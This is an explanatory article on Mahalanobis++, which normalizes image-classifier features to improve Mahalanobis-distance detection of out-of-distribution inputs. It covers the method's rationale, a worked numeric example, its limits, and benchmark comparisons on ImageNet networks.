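# Mahalanobis++: Normalizing Features to Detect Out-of-Distribution Inputs

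## What is the Mahalanobis detector, and what was wrong with it?

Mahalanobis++ is a method for recognizing images that belong to none of the categories an image classifier was trained on. Müller and Hein (2025) proposed it as a small change to an older method, the Mahalanobis detector. The older detector works very well on some neural networks and badly on others that classify images just as accurately.

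### Out-of-distribution detection

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly used to train and compare image classifiers. It has no class for French fries. Given a photo of French fries, a classifier trained on ImageNet still scores all 1,000 classes and returns the one with the highest score, often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such a photo before anyone relies on the label. Depending on the application, the system can then ask a person, switch to a safe state or give no answer. Photos that show one of the 1,000 classes are in-distribution (ID), and the detector should let them pass. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict definition, under which an image is OOD only if it contains no object from any of the classes, even in the background.

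A post-hoc detector works with an already trained network without changing its weights, while some other detectors require a special training procedure. Post-hoc detectors are practical today because the strongest image models are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and people who download these models can rarely repeat the training.

The simplest post-hoc detector rejects an image when the network's confidence, the largest of its 1,000 class probabilities, is low. Other detectors use the features, the vector the network computes just before its final classification layer. In the network SwinV2-B, this vector has 1,024 entries. The final layer only has to tell the known classes apart, so it can assign high confidence to an image whose features are unlike those of any training image.

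### The detector step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treated each class as a cloud of points in feature space and measured how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The first step averages the features of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$:

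$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

The second step estimates how features spread around their class means, with one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{T}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training images. This shared matrix is a weighted average of the classes' separate covariance matrices. Pooling helps in practice because a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has little more than a thousand images per class from which to estimate them.

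For a new image, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{T}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big), \qquad D(x)=\min_c d_c(x)$$

The inverse matrix rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose an image's features lie 2 units from a class mean along one direction. If the training features have a variance of 4 in that direction, the deviation adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the distance. If the variance is 0.25, it adds 16. The detector therefore penalizes an image most for differing from its class in ways that training images almost never do.

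In the last step, the detector compares $D(x)$ with a threshold and rejects the image as OOD if $D(x)$ is larger. Many papers use the negative, $-D(x)$, as a confidence score, which only reverses the order of the images.

Two assumptions lie behind these formulas:

1. The features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.
2. All classes have the same covariance matrix.

If both assumptions hold, a small $d_c(x)$ means that the features are probable under class $c$, and a large $D(x)$ means that they are improbable under every class. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" such Gaussians, because features that satisfy the two assumptions lead, by Bayes' rule, to class probabilities of the same form as those from the softmax, a network's usual output layer. This doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, since features with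 quite different distributions can also produce softmax probabilities.

They also found that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number set SVHN, all collections of small images. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but it is weaker evidence about the outer edges of the clouds, on which OOD detection depends.

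The original method also slightly perturbed the input image and took a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network. In an early test of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, these additions raised the share of OOD images caught from 54.5% with the plain distance to 96.4%. Softmax confidence caught 32.5%. Later work has nevertheless moved to the plain distance on the final features, which is the version Mahalanobis++ modifies.

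Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, introduced a variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance $d_0(x)$ under a single Gaussian fitted to all training features without regard to class:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c d_c(x)-d_0(x)$$

With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, they found that the two kinds of image differed along only about 120 directions of feature space. The many other directions added similar amounts to the distance for both, which obscured the difference. Subtracting $d_0$ largely cancels those contributions. This clearly improved detection for networks that weren't fine-tuned on the ID data, but for a fine-tuned vision transformer the plain distance did slightly better.

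### How researchers measure success

The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that the detector then wrongly accepts, and random guessing gives an FPR of 95%. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image has a larger distance than a random ID image, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

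Both numbers depend on which OOD images are used. For ImageNet, Müller and Hein use five test sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in what the images show, while the far-OOD sets also differ visibly in the kind of image. Near-OOD detection is harder, and according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), earlier research had emphasized it less.

| Test set | Content | Group | Images that in fact show an ImageNet class |
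|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 hand-checked classes | near | none intended |
| SSB-hard | 1,000 other categories, selected by their distance from ImageNet's in a word hierarchy | near | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photos of 110 plant species | far | 2.5% |
| OpenImages-O | 17,632 varied photos, selected by human labellers | far | 4.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 surface patterns | far | 25.6% |

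The last column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets. Two other popular sets were worse, with ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images in Places and 57.0% of those in Species. Some categories overlapped with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with hay. In other cases the object was incidental, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped".

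Such images distort the results because the evaluation penalizes a detector for correctly accepting them. This affects better models more. In one example, a vision transformer recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside an empty desert road, and the evaluation counted this as an error. A weaker network missed the pole and rejected the image, which the evaluation counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the FPR of the Mahalanobis detector fell by 33.2 percentage points and that of the confidence baseline by 25.6.

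They built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid the problem. They looked at every image themselves and left out doubtful cases. For instance, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's orangutan class is labelled with both the general word and the scientific name of the Bornean species. The benchmark still includes SSB-hard, on which even a perfect detector would have an FPR well above zero, so results on NINCO deserve more weight than the average over all five sets.

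### Strong on one network, weak on the next

Early results on large networks were promising. In *ViM* (2022), the Mahalanobis detector was one of the two best methods on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other was ViM itself, which combines features with class scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues then tried eleven detection methods on a much wider range of networks. The best combination of all was a ViT with the Mahalanobis detector. On other networks of almost the same accuracy, the same detector could do worse than plain confidence:

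| Network | ImageNet accuracy | FPR on NINCO, confidence | FPR on NINCO, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 86.3% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (noisy student) | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% |

For example, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 3% of the photos of French fries, one of NINCO's 64 classes, with the ViT and 82% with the ConvNeXt. The relative Mahalanobis distance gave more consistent results across networks but did worse than the plain distance on the best ViTs.

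Bitterwolf and colleagues also wrote 17 "unit tests", sets of simple synthetic images such as noise, coloured stripes or a uniformly black frame. A broken or covered camera can produce images of this kind, and any usable detector should reject them. A detector failed a test if its FPR exceeded 10%. The plain and the relative Mahalanobis detectors each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, the plain detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while the confidence baseline rejected them all.

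Classification accuracy did not explain the pattern. With the confidence baseline, FPR fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose, but this relation disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues gave each network its best detector. A later study of 56 convolutional networks and four ViTs, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), also concluded that better accuracy does not guarantee better detection. The successful ViTs had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues suspected that this explained their results. It could not be the whole explanation, since the SwinV2-B, the ConvNeXt-B and the DeiT3-B in the table had the same kind of pretraining.

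*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) therefore compared 296 ViTs with nearly the same architecture but different training. Of these, 222 came from a study of augreg, Steiner and colleagues' recipe for data augmentation and regularization. The rest started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. ImageNet-21K pretraining with the Mahalanobis detector again gave the lowest FPR on NINCO, below 30% at best. With CLIP pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector had no advantage over methods based on class scores.

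More surprisingly, the detector's performance on synthetic images could depend on small differences in training settings. One pretrained network was fine-tuned on ImageNet twice, with learning rates (the size of each training step) of 0.03 and 0.01. The two classifiers had similar accuracies (83.9% and 84.5%) and similar Mahalanobis FPRs on NINCO (34.1% and 31.9%). On the synthetic images, however, the first had a mean FPR of 48.1% and failed 14 of the 17 tests, while the second had a mean FPR of 0.0% and failed none.

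All the ViT-B/16 networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining and the larger learning rate had a mean FPR above 27% on the synthetic images. With the smaller rate, most had a mean FPR close to zero, and all of them did if pretraining had also used the larger of two settings for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The images were not difficult, since a detector based on the highest class score rejected almost all of them on the same networks.

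The 2024 study thus recommended pretraining on ImageNet-21K with larger weight decay, then fine-tuning with a small learning rate. Müller and Hein tentatively suggested that weight decay gives the feature space a favourable structure and that a small learning rate preserves it, but they did not identify that structure. The recipe is also of limited use for a post-hoc detector, because its users usually can't control how the network was trained.

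Their 2025 paper compared two networks. A SwinV2-B, a different checkpoint from the one in the 2023 comparison, had an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1% and an FPR of 58.2% on NINCO with the Mahalanobis detector. A ViT-B16 trained with augreg had a lower accuracy, 84.5%, but an FPR of only 31.3%. With plain confidence as the detector, the order reverses, with FPRs of 48.2% for the SwinV2-B and 56.8% for the ViT. The problem therefore had to be how the SwinV2-B's features fit the Mahalanobis detector's assumptions, not a general weakness at OOD detection. Müller and Hein traced it to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more in the SwinV2-B than the Gaussian model allows.

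## Why do feature norms mislead the detector, and what does normalization change?

If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution in a high-dimensional space, almost all of its feature vectors should have nearly the same length, or feature norm $\|\phi(x)\|_2$. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and with a thousand entries, the chance deviations of the individual squares largely cancel out in that sum.

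### The lengths a Gaussian predicts

Müller and Hein put this into a lemma. Let $X$ be a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Rotating the coordinate axes leaves lengths unchanged, so one can choose axes along which the coordinates are independent. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along axis $i$ and $\mu_i$ for the mean along it. Each squared coordinate then has mean $\lambda_i+\mu_i^2$ and variance $2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i$. Adding over all axes gives

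$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X\|_2^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|_2^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big(\|X\|_2^2\big)=\sum_i\big(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\big),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a random quantity strays from its mean, completes the lemma:

$$P\Big(\big|\,\|X\|_2^2-(\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|_2^2)\big|\ge\epsilon\Big)\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\|X\|_2^2)}{\epsilon^2}$$

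If a vector has 1,024 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared norm has mean 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. Its norm is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. About one such vector in 200 has a norm below 30 or above 34.

The concentration is weaker if a few directions carry most of the variance, because then only a few terms of the sum matter. So the lemma alone doesn't determine how much a real network's feature norms should vary. To find out, Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians the detector fitted to SwinV2-B's training features, and compared their norms with those of the actual features. The random vectors had norms close to the average for their class. The actual norms varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, with far more extreme values than the Gaussians would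 produce.

The same comparison across four ViT-B16 networks, which share an architecture, showed widely varying norms in three of them. The exception was the augreg network, on which the Mahalanobis detector had worked well. One of the other three, augreg2, was fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint as augreg, but with a different learning rate and data augmentation. It classifies slightly better than augreg despite its irregular norms. Pretraining alone therefore can't explain why augreg's norms are regular.

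### How length affects the score

On the SwinV2-B, irregular feature norms affect the Mahalanobis distance. When Müller and Hein plotted the two for test images, images with long feature vectors had large distances and images with short ones had small distances, whether they were ID or OOD. The detector therefore tends to mistake OOD images with small norms for ID. The same correlation appeared on a ConvNeXt and on a ViT with CLIP pretraining, but not on the augreg ViT.

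A correlation could have another cause, so Mahalanobis++ also tested the effect of feature length directly. The experiment scaled the SwinV2-B features of every OOD image by a factor and left the ID features unchanged. A positive factor changes a vector's length but not its direction. Doubling the lengths brought the FPR to zero. Halving them made every OOD image pass as ID. Every smaller factor did the same, including zero, which turns all the OOD images into the same vector of zeros.

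The result for doubling is not very surprising, since any vector will leave all the class clouds if stretched enough, even when the Gaussian model fits perfectly. The result for shrinking is more informative about the fit. The distance from the zero vector to class $c$ is $\hat\mu_c^{T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$, so the zero vector can pass as in-distribution only if at least one class mean is close to the origin relative to the shared covariance. If the classes were tight clouds around separate means, the origin should lie outside all of them.

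This may also explain why the detector accepted black frames and other synthetic images in the earlier tests. An image with little variation often produces weak activations throughout the network, which result in a feature vector with a small norm. Müller and Hein measured the feature norms of such images and found them fairly small on most networks.

### The Mahalanobis++ procedure

Their remedy is to discard the length and keep only the direction. This is called l2-normalization:

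$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the features of all training images and divide each vector by its norm.
2. Estimate the class means and the shared covariance matrix from these normalized features.
3. For a new image, compute the features and divide them by their norm.
4. Score the image and apply a threshold as in the original detector, with the threshold set anew for the new distances.

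The second step matters because the old means and covariance describe vectors of a different scale. The new class means are averages of unit vectors, so they lie slightly inside the unit sphere, and the method doesn't rescale them to length one. The method adds no hyperparameter to the original detector, needs no OOD examples for tuning, and also works with the relative Mahalanobis distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* later introduced a version with an adjustable normalization.

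### A worked example

A constructed example with two features shows how normalization can change the detector's decision. Class A has four training points with long vectors: (12, 0), (28, 0), (20, 5) and (20, −5). Class B has four with short vectors: (0, 2.4), (0, 5.6), (1, 4) and (−1, 4). The OOD point is (3, 3). For simplicity, the threshold is the largest distance of any training point.

The class means are (20, 0) and (0, 4). Along the horizontal axis, class A has a variance of 32 and class B a variance of 0.5. The shared covariance matrix averages them to 16.25. Along the vertical axis the variances are 12.5 and 1.28, with an average of 6.89. The distance from the OOD point to class B is then

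$$\frac{(3-0)^2}{16.25}+\frac{(3-4)^2}{6.89}\approx 0.70.$$

The largest distance of a training point is $8^2/16.25\approx3.94$, and the OOD point is well below that, so the detector accepts it. Horizontally, the OOD point is more than four of class B's own standard deviations from the mean of B, but less than one standard deviation under the shared matrix. The long vectors of class A cause the detector to accept points too far from class B.

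After normalization, the class means are about (0.985, 0) and (0, 0.985), and the shared variance is about 0.0148 along both axes. The OOD point becomes (0.707, 0.707), and its distance to either class is

$$\frac{(0.707-0.985)^2+0.707^2}{0.0148}\approx 39.0.$$

| Points | Distance before | Normalized points | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 0), (28, 0) | 3.94 | (1, 0) | 0.02 |
| A: (20, ±5) | 3.63 | (0.97, ±0.24) | 3.98 |
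| B: (0, 2.4), (0, 5.6) | 0.37 | (0, 1) | 0.02 |
| B: (±1, 4) | 0.06 | (±0.24, 0.97) | 3.98 |
| OOD: (3, 3) | 0.70 | (0.71, 0.71) | 39.0 |

The detector now rejects the OOD point because its direction is 45 degrees from both classes, while every training point is within about 14 degrees of the direction of its class mean.

Normalization can also make the detector miss OOD images. Suppose an OOD image has the features (60, 0). The original detector rejects it, with a distance of about 98. After normalization, the image coincides with two of class A's training points, and the detector accepts it, with a distance of 0.02. Mahalanobis++ cannot detect an OOD image that differs from a class only in the length of its feature vector, so the method depends on such images being rare.

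### Does normalization improve the fit?

Müller and Hein checked the detector's two assumptions separately. They used quantile-quantile (QQ) plots to check the first, that each class is Gaussian. They subtracted the class mean from every training feature, took the values along one direction of feature space, divided them by their standard deviation, and plotted their quantiles against those of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would give a straight diagonal line. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, the original features departed strongly from the line at the ends in three directions each, which indicates heavy tails. The normalized features were closer to the line. For the augreg ViT, the original features were already close to the line, and normalization made almost no difference.

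These plots combine the images of all classes. A mixture of narrow and wide classes has heavy tails even if each class is exactly Gaussian, so the plots cannot show whether the first assumption (each class is Gaussian) or the second (all classes have the same covariance) fails.

For the second assumption, they calculated how far each class's variance is from the shared variance. With $\hat\Sigma_c$ as the covariance matrix of class $c$ alone, let

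$$A_c=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma\big)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^{T}A_c\,u$ is the difference between the class variance and the shared variance, after a rescaling that makes the shared variance 1 in every direction. The deviation score is the average square of this difference over all directions, which has a simple formula in $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^{T}A_c\,u)^2\big]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

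Müller and Hein averaged it over the classes. A score of zero would mean that all classes have exactly the same covariance matrix.

| Network | Original features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is an average of squares, so its square root gives the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance. On the SwinV2-B, this difference was about 51% before normalization and 35% afterwards. On the augreg network, it was about 22% both times. Normalization therefore brings the SwinV2-B closer to the assumption of a shared variance, but not as close as the augreg network is without it.

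In the worked example, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.49. The two classes now have the same total variance, but they still spread in different directions, because points near a class mean on a sphere can vary only at right angles to that mean, and those directions differ between classes. Normalization removes differences in scale between classes but can't make their covariance matrices identical.

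Another check used the 5% of ID test images that the detector wrongly rejects. If the shared covariance fitted every class equally well, these images would be spread evenly over the classes. On the SwinV2-B, they came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and from 728 afterwards. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet's usual test set, rejecting 5% at random would affect about 920 classes. Normalization therefore spreads the errors more evenly, but some classes still account for more than their share.

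### How far the explanation goes

Normalized features cannot be exactly Gaussian, because they all have norm 1 and, by the lemma, the norm of a Gaussian vector varies unless its covariance is zero. This matters less in high dimensions. If points are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, their values along any one direction are very nearly normally distributed, so the difference would hardly be visible in QQ plots, which show one direction at a time.

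Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, used the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is defined on the sphere. Its density for a unit vector $z$ in class $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^{T}z)$, where $\mu_c$ is the central direction of the class and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class clusters around it, so only the angle between $z$ and $\mu_c$ matters. They objected that the Mahalanobis distance places a strong Gaussian assumption on such features, and by default they used nearest neighbours instead. Still, the Mahalanobis distance can rank images usefully even when its Gaussian model is wrong for the sphere. In their own comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it had a slightly lower average FPR than nearest neighbours on features from their training method, 44.4% against 46.9%. On features from a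 more standard training method it did worse than nearest neighbours, 67.2% against 60.2%.

A more serious gap is that the scaling experiment doesn't show that a more Gaussian distribution causes fewer detection errors. It shows that the norm affects the detector's score, but normalization changes the norms and the fit at the same time. Comparing networks doesn't close the gap either. The ConvNeXtV2-B has a deviation score of 0.23, almost as high as the SwinV2-B's 0.26, but the original detector's FPR on NINCO was 30.3%, about half of what it was on the SwinV2-B. The augreg2 network has a lower deviation score than both, 0.14, but an FPR of 69.8%. Unequal class variances are evidently not enough to predict how badly the detector will do.

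One could try to improve the fit without changing the norms by using Gaussian mixture models, which can give each class its own covariance matrix and so remove the second assumption. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to use these models as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have so far failed. These failures aren't strong evidence against their explanation, because ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate separate matrices reliably.

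The augreg networks fit this explanation well. In the base-size and large-size versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the feature norms vary little, the tails are much lighter than in other networks, and norm and distance are uncorrelated. If irregular norms are the problem, normalization should not help here, and it does not improve detection on either network. Müller and Hein leave open why augreg produces such features. Fine-tuning is a possible cause, given the irregular norms of augreg2 and the effect of the learning rate in their 2024 study.

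However, small norms can't fully explain the detector's failures. The main text attributes SwinV2-B's poor results to the many OOD images with comparatively small norms, but the appendix compares norms across networks and finds that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have larger norms than ID images. Both can be true, since a group with a higher average norm can still include many short vectors. The worked example suggests another way the detector can miss an OOD image. The OOD point has a norm of 4.2, well within class B's range of 2.4 to 5.6, and the detector accepts it as ID because class A inflates the shared covariance. Normalization addresses both problems, but the published analyses don't show how many of the missed images are due to each.

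The appendix result also matters for detectors that use the feature norm as a sign of OOD data. Earlier work, mostly on simple networks with very long training, had found that OOD images usually have smaller norms. Müller and Hein conclude that this doesn't hold in general and that norm-based detectors may need special training. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) used such training. It normalized the features during training, then scored images at test time by the unnormalized features' norm, which Mahalanobis++ discards.

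### Earlier uses of normalization

Earlier work on OOD detection had already divided features by their norm. The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector normalizes all features and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest training image. Cosine detectors use the angle between an image's features and a reference vector for each class. Both ignore the features' length, but neither accounts for features varying more in some directions than in others.

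The Mahalanobis distance scales each principal direction of feature space by its variance, and Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) showed in *SSD* why this is useful. They tested how well each direction alone separated CIFAR-10, as ID data, from CIFAR-100, as OOD data. The directions with the most variance separated the two worst, although they dominate an ordinary Euclidean distance.

Their detector already divided features by their norm before computing the Mahalanobis distance. But it required training the network with contrastive learning, which teaches it to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The SSD+ version also uses class labels. Ming and colleagues' method, CIDER, likewise trains with unit-length vectors, pulling each image's vector towards the central direction of its class and pushing the classes apart.

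Müller and Hein point out that these methods normalize features at test time because they had already normalized during training. They added normalization to the Mahalanobis detector for ordinary pretrained networks, which had not been trained with it. It was not obvious that this would help, because a network trained without such a constraint could have stored useful information in the length of its feature vectors. The contrast with SSD is slightly weaker than this suggests, because Sehwag and colleagues normalized different layers in training and testing. During training, they normalized the output of a small extra network placed on top of the features. At test time, they normalized the features themselves, which training had constrained only indirectly.

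## How well does Mahalanobis++ work compared with other detectors?

Normalization discards any useful information in the length of a feature vector, so only tests can show whether it helps more than it harms. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 public ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. The models are transformers (DeiT3, EVA02, SwinV2, and ViTs with augreg, CLIP or other training), ConvNeXts, ResNets, EfficientNets and one Mixer. Judging by the checkpoint names, 18 were trained only on ImageNet and 26 were first pretrained on larger datasets.

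The paper compares 16 detectors on every network. Four of them use the plain or relative Mahalanobis distance, each with and without normalization, and the other 12 are competing methods. The comparison measures false positive rate (FPR) on the five OpenOOD test sets.

### How the main rivals score an image

The simplest alternative is plain confidence, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed. Confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores, so adding the same amount to all 1,000 scores doesn't change it. An image that matches every class poorly can therefore still get a high confidence.

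The energy score, computed from the class scores $o_c$ as $\log\sum_c e^{o_c}$, avoids this because it is high only if at least one class score is high in absolute terms. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which an ID image and a house-number image from SVHN have almost the same confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but clearly different energy scores (11.19 and 7.11).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposes KNN, which uses only the normalized features and makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. In these tests, its score was the distance to the 1,000th nearest training image.

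The other two main competing detectors combine features and class scores. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) introduced NNguide, which multiplies an image's energy score by its average similarity to the nearest training images. Neighbours with high energy scores count more in this average. Class scores can stay high far from all training data, and the similarity factor lowers them there.

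ViM looks for the directions in which the training features vary most, 512 of the 1,024 for a SwinV2-B. It then measures the length of the part of the new feature vector that lies outside those directions, called the residual $r(x)$, and converts it into the score of an additional "OOD class". As *ViM* shows, this ranks images in the same order as

$$\alpha\,\|r(x)\|_2-\log\sum_c e^{o_c},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that brings the residual to the scale of the class scores. An image looks OOD if its residual is large or its energy score is low.

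For the other detectors, Müller and Hein mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers and did not tune them for each network. Mahalanobis++ has no settings to tune, so the comparison shows what a user would get without tuning, but tuning would probably improve some of the other detectors.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the average FPR over the 44 networks, in percent.

| Detector | All five sets | NINCO | Far-OOD sets |
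|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| Confidence | 52.7 | 58.9 | 44.0 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 61.5 | 35.1 |
| NNguide | 44.8 | 55.1 | 32.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 | 28.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 | 30.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38.9 | 43.2 | 29.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

GEN, another score based on class probabilities, was the best of the seven rivals not shown, with 43.6% over all five sets. Several detectors without normalization were about equally good on average, and Mahalanobis++ was about 7 points better than any of them. The top ranking is the same by AUC, where normalization raised the Mahalanobis detector's average from 89.1% to 91.2%.

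Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR than the plain Mahalanobis detector on 41 of the 44 networks. Müller and Hein count 30 networks on which it was the best of all 16 detectors, though the rounded figures in their table give 29. On the other 15, the best detector was the normalized relative distance six times, ViM five times, the plain Mahalanobis detector three times, and Ash, which prunes small entries from the feature vector, once. Ash's FPR averaged 90.7% over all networks, barely better than guessing, so a detector can do well on one network and poorly on others.

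On SwinV2-B, where the original detector had clearly failed, Mahalanobis++ lowered the FPR on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same FPR as the plain detector on the augreg ViT. It also improved on the other four sets, and the average FPR fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Rivals remained clearly ahead only on SSB-hard, where the energy score had an FPR of 47.8% against 62.0% for Mahalanobis++. This gap is hard to interpret because so many SSB-hard images show an ImageNet class.

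The lowest FPR on NINCO was 18.4%, for Mahalanobis++ on a large ConvNeXtV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The plain detector had 34.6% on the same network. The best result without any normalization was 20.3%, for GEN on the large EVA02, the most accurate network in the study. On that network, the FPR over all five sets was 17.7% for Mahalanobis++ and 18.0% for ViM. Mahalanobis++ therefore offers only a small gain when the network can be chosen freely, but it can help much more when the network is fixed. On a newer and harder benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also found Mahalanobis-type scores best on six of eight networks, but by small margins.

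### Is it the normalization or the covariance?

Mahalanobis++ does better than KNN and the angle-based cosine detectors, which also ignore the length of the features, so normalization alone does not explain its advantage. On the SwinV2-B, the FPR on NINCO was 31.3% with Mahalanobis++, 45.9% with the best angle-based detector, and 57.2% with KNN.

Müller and Hein compared Mahalanobis++ with KNN, NNguide and two angle-based detectors on NINCO, using all 44 networks. One of these other detectors beat Mahalanobis++ on only two networks, an EfficientNet and a ResNet, and by little more than a point. The inverse covariance matrix evidently helps a great deal.

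Modelling the normalized features in more detail did not help. A Gaussian mixture model fitted to them had an average FPR of 56.3%, which is worse than using the classifier's confidence alone.

KNN's weak results contrast with those of Sun and colleagues, who found it better than the Mahalanobis detector when both used the same CIFAR-10 network, with an average FPR of 29.2% against 37.9%. They also found that KNN works best when training has packed each class tightly together in feature space. Ordinary ImageNet networks often lack this property, which may explain the difference. NNguide also beat the Mahalanobis detector in Park and colleagues' original tests, with an FPR of 34.2% against 39.3% on a ViT and 16.5% against 32.2% on a RegNet, a convolutional network. However, those tests used only four networks, and one of the five test sets, Places, is heavily contaminated.

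### Plain or relative distance?

On NINCO, the two normalized Mahalanobis detectors are practically tied on average, at 42.9% and 43.2%. Each was better on 22 networks, but which one was better varied with pretraining. According to a count from the paper's table, the relative form was better on 15 of the 18 networks trained only on ImageNet, and Mahalanobis++ was better on 19 of the 26 with larger pretraining.

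The relative distance was originally meant for near-OOD images, and only on those does it perform about as well as Mahalanobis++. On the far-OOD sets, its average FPR was 29.3% with normalization, against 23.0% for Mahalanobis++. Normalization improved it by only 1.2 points there. Mahalanobis++ is thus the safer choice if the kind of OOD image is unknown. The relative distance is worth trying for a network without larger-scale pretraining that will mostly receive near-OOD images.

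### Where normalization did not help

Three networks did worse with Mahalanobis++ than with the plain detector, averaged over the five sets:

| Network | Plain | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The two ViTs are the augreg networks, whose feature norms were already regular, so normalization had little to correct. It hurt them mostly on near-OOD images, where the large one went from 36.4% to 41.9%, compared with 10.7% to 11.8% on the far-OOD sets. The length of the feature vector apparently holds some useful information on these networks. The losses are small compared with the gains elsewhere, but the plain detector on the large augreg ViT remains one of the best combinations in the study.

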